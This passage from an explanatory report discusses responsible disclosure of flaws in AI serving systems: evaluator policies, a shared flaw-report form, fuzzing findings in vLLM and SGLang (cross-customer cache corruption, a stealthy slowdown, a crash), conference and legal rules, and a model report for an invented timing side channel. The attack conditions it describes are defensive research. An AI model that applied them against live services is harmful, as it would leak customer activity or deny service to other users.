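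Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find to meet this requirement. An AI company can therefore read such an evaluator's terms before testing begins. The requirement applies to evaluators, so an academic who discovers an attack in a laboratory may have no comparable policy to follow.

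### Sending one report to many companies

An attack on a common serving technique may affect dozens of providers. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked researchers to submit a separate report to each affected organization. That is a lot of work for an attack that may affect none of them. McDonald and Bar Or got very uneven replies when they notified 28 providers about *Whisper Leak*.

In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 other researchers proposed a shared process with three main parts. The first is a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies the flaw violates, and includes tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw appears in a model's outputs, the report should also include how often it occurs. The second is legal language that companies can adopt to protect good-faith research. The third is a Disclosure Coordination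 Center, which would pass each report to the developers, hosts and other companies that need it.

A center would help most when the finder can't tell who is affected. Providers rarely publish their batching or quantization settings, and *Quantamination* could name vulnerable frameworks but not the services that used them. But sending details to more recipients increases the risk of a leak before the fix, and Longpre and Appel acknowledge that flaws found in many systems make early reporting riskier. A leak matters less if nobody can use the attack yet.

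A year later, Longpre and colleagues built part of this process. FLARE-AI is an open-source web form that covers any AI system and accepts all kinds of flaws, whether or not they have caused harm. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A researcher's answers in FLARE-AI determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can have up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organizations' software can read. The researcher can download the file or have the system send it to selected developers, security agencies and flaw databases. By default, the server doesn't keep a copy.

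The forms the team surveyed varied widely. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a US research organization, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They identified ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, which the team corrected. The sessions tested whether people could use the form. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

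FLARE-AI would accept an impractical attack, which is an improvement on most bounties. But its opening questions don't distinguish an attack that anyone could carry out today from one that requires control of a whole batch, because the reporter would probably answer yes to the second question in both cases. Longpre and Appel's list of what a standard report should contain also omits the attacker's assumptions and the obstacles to an attack. A reporter can put these in the description, but a recipient who sorts hundreds of reports by their tags might not see them. Required fields for the access an attacker needs and for what currently prevents the attack would solve most of this.

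### Reporting to the maintainers of serving software

Flaws in open-source serving software are easier to report because the code is public and the maintainers are known. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM and SGLang with a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs and checks for failures. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, varies the timing and combination of requests from several customers, because many faults appear only when requests overlap. Each request is valid, and an attacker needs only ordinary access.

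The paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, though its breakdown by type adds up to 13. The maintainers had confirmed ten, two of which had CVE numbers. The findings differed greatly in how useful they would be to an attacker.

One cache fault silently changed other customers' answers. In all ten trials, the server answered 63 instead of 87 to a school arithmetic problem when it processed the problem alongside the attacker's request. But the attacker couldn't control what the wrong answer would be, and changing the text of the attacking request didn't change it. The threat model also doesn't include the ability to pick a victim. The fault is serious for anyone who relies on the answers, but it would be hard to use for a planned attack.

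Another fault was much more practical to exploit. A single client, running one request at a time, almost stopped a vLLM server from answering anyone else, and the server reported no errors. Only 16 of the other customers' requests received a first token in 47 minutes, and the median wait for those was 18.8 seconds instead of about 12 milliseconds.

Zhao and colleagues reported every finding to the projects and ran all their tests on servers they controlled. They published the fuzzer but planned to withhold the exact triggers until disclosure was complete. The paper omits the trigger for the cache fault and the request settings for the slowdown, but it describes in considerable detail the conditions for a third fault, which crashes SGLang.

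Withholding the triggers probably gave defenders only a little extra time. GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes, so someone with the published tool might find it again just as quickly. Defenders can also use the tool to test their own servers, which is a good reason to release it. Most of the protection came from notifying the maintainers, who could start on a fix before the paper drew attention to this kind of fault.

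The two CVE numbers show that the usual security process can work for serving software, but it works less well for risky settings. Maintainers might not have given the leak in *Quantamination* a CVE, because it came from a setting rather than a programming error.

### What conferences ask authors to state

Conference rules affect disclosure because academics usually want to publish at conferences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the leading security conferences, told authors in its 2025 call for papers that notifying vendors 45 to 90 days before publication was consistent with their ethical obligations. Authors had to explain in the submission what they had done or planned to do about any vulnerability. They didn't have to notify anyone before submitting, so the embargo could overlap with peer review.

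That rule applied to vulnerabilities in deployed systems. Even if nobody had deployed the design a paper studied, a reviewer could reasonably ask how the authors had checked that.

In 2025, the USENIX Security Symposium required every paper to discuss ethics. It also expected authors to share their code and data or justify withholding them. An embargo on an unfixed flaw could serve as a justification.

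Machine-learning conferences have asked for less. The International Conference on Machine Learning requires a statement on a paper's broader impact, but in 2025 it let authors use a stock sentence if they saw nothing to highlight. Its instructions didn't specifically ask whether authors had notified the makers of affected software. *Quantamination*, which appeared there in 2026, doesn't mention notifying anyone. Many attacks on inference appear at these conferences, so asking about notification on the submission form could make a real difference. Authors with nobody to notify could say so and briefly explain why.

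Anonymous review causes a smaller problem. Zhao and colleagues removed links to their bug reports partly because the links would have identified them, so reviewers had to take their word for what they had reported and when.

### What the law protects

US law gives researchers limited protection. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits access to computers without authorization. In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors.

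In the European Union, legal protection for researchers varies by country. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires each member state to name a coordinator who can mediate between the person who finds a flaw and the company responsible for it. The directive encourages but doesn't require governments to protect researchers from prosecution. Belgium has offered protection since 2023, on conditions that include reporting the flaw to the national cybersecurity agency and getting its agreement before publishing. Researchers who rely on the Belgian law give up some control over when they publish.

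Researchers studying impractical attacks need nobody's permission to probe an open model on their own machines. Those who test a commercial service usually have a paid account, so they are more likely to breach its terms of use than to access it without authorization. As Longpre and Appel point out, these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which could describe a model-extraction experiment or a timing test with thousands of requests. The provider's safe harbor may therefore matter more than any statute.

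Newer AI laws have done little to change this. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post on disclose.io's blog, examines ten bills in seven US states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers and create no new offenses for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for authorized security work that uses an advanced AI model.

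The post argues that the effect on researchers will be indirect. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to make its models refuse requests that look like hacking, and little reason to check whether the user has permission. This is a prediction, but Green had already encountered such refusals while testing encrypted reasoning. Connecticut's law comes closest to separating authorized testing from attacks, because it counts only unauthorized access as a cyberattack.

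### A model report

The following report concerns an invented attack on an invented serving program, ServeKit. Some applications need a model's reply in a fixed format, such as a form with named fields. ServeKit converts the format into rules that restrict which token can come next, and stores the rules for an hour after their last use. If an optional setting is on, all customers share the stored rules, so a fast reply suggests that someone recently used the same format.

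| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | One customer can test whether another recently used a known output format. The attack reveals no prompts or replies and doesn't work with the default settings. |
| Recipients | ServeKit's maintainers and two companies that advertise hosting with ServeKit |
| Attacker's knowledge | The exact text of the format |
| Attacker's access | One ordinary customer account |
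| Attacker's aim | To learn whether anyone is using the format |
| Evidence | Tests on a private server with two accounts. With 25 measurements each, 489 of 500 trials gave the right answer. |
| Systems possibly affected | ServeKit 3.1 to 3.4 with sharing turned on. Other programs that share stored formats may have the same flaw. The tests included no commercial service. |
| Proposed fix | Include the customer's identity in the key for each stored format. Each customer's first use of a format would then take about 40 milliseconds longer. |
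| Temporary protection | Turn sharing off |
| Question for the hosting companies | Do you turn sharing on? |
| Notice and publication | Notice on January 11, 2027, and publication with code on February 10. Publication moves forward if the fix comes out sooner, and back if the maintainers need more time and propose a date. |

A second table explains why the attack is impractical and what could change that.

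| Obstacle | Why it matters now | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Sharing is off by default | An operator turns it on to save processing time, or a new version changes the default |
| Access | The attacker needs an exact copy of the format | A company publishes the format in its code or documentation |
| Noise | A stored format saves 40 milliseconds, but network delay has a standard deviation of 50 | The attacker rents a machine near the server, or the service reports its processing time |
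| Small consequence | The attacker learns that somebody used the format, but not who | Only one company uses the format, or its field names describe a secret project |

The noise entry needs a calculation to show the recipient how much protection the noise gives. Suppose the attacker sets a cutoff halfway between the two average response times, 20 milliseconds from each. If the delays follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, a single measurement falls on the wrong side about 34% of the time. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces the standard deviation to 50/√25 = 10 milliseconds, which puts the cutoff two standard deviations from each average and lowers the error rate to about 2%.

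Each measurement stores the format again, so the attacker has to wait more than an hour before the next one. The 25 measurements therefore take at least a day, and the victim has to keep using the format throughout. An application that handles customer forms around the clock would meet that condition, but a person who uses the format once would not. Researchers should report that noise alone is a weak defense for busy applications.

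The embargo is only 30 days because the fix is small, the default setting is safe and operators can turn sharing off in the meantime. If one of the hosting companies replied that it had turned sharing on for thousands of customers, the researcher would have a good reason to allow more time. If nobody replied, the researcher could publish on February 10 without waiting for permission, since they had announced the date in the first message.
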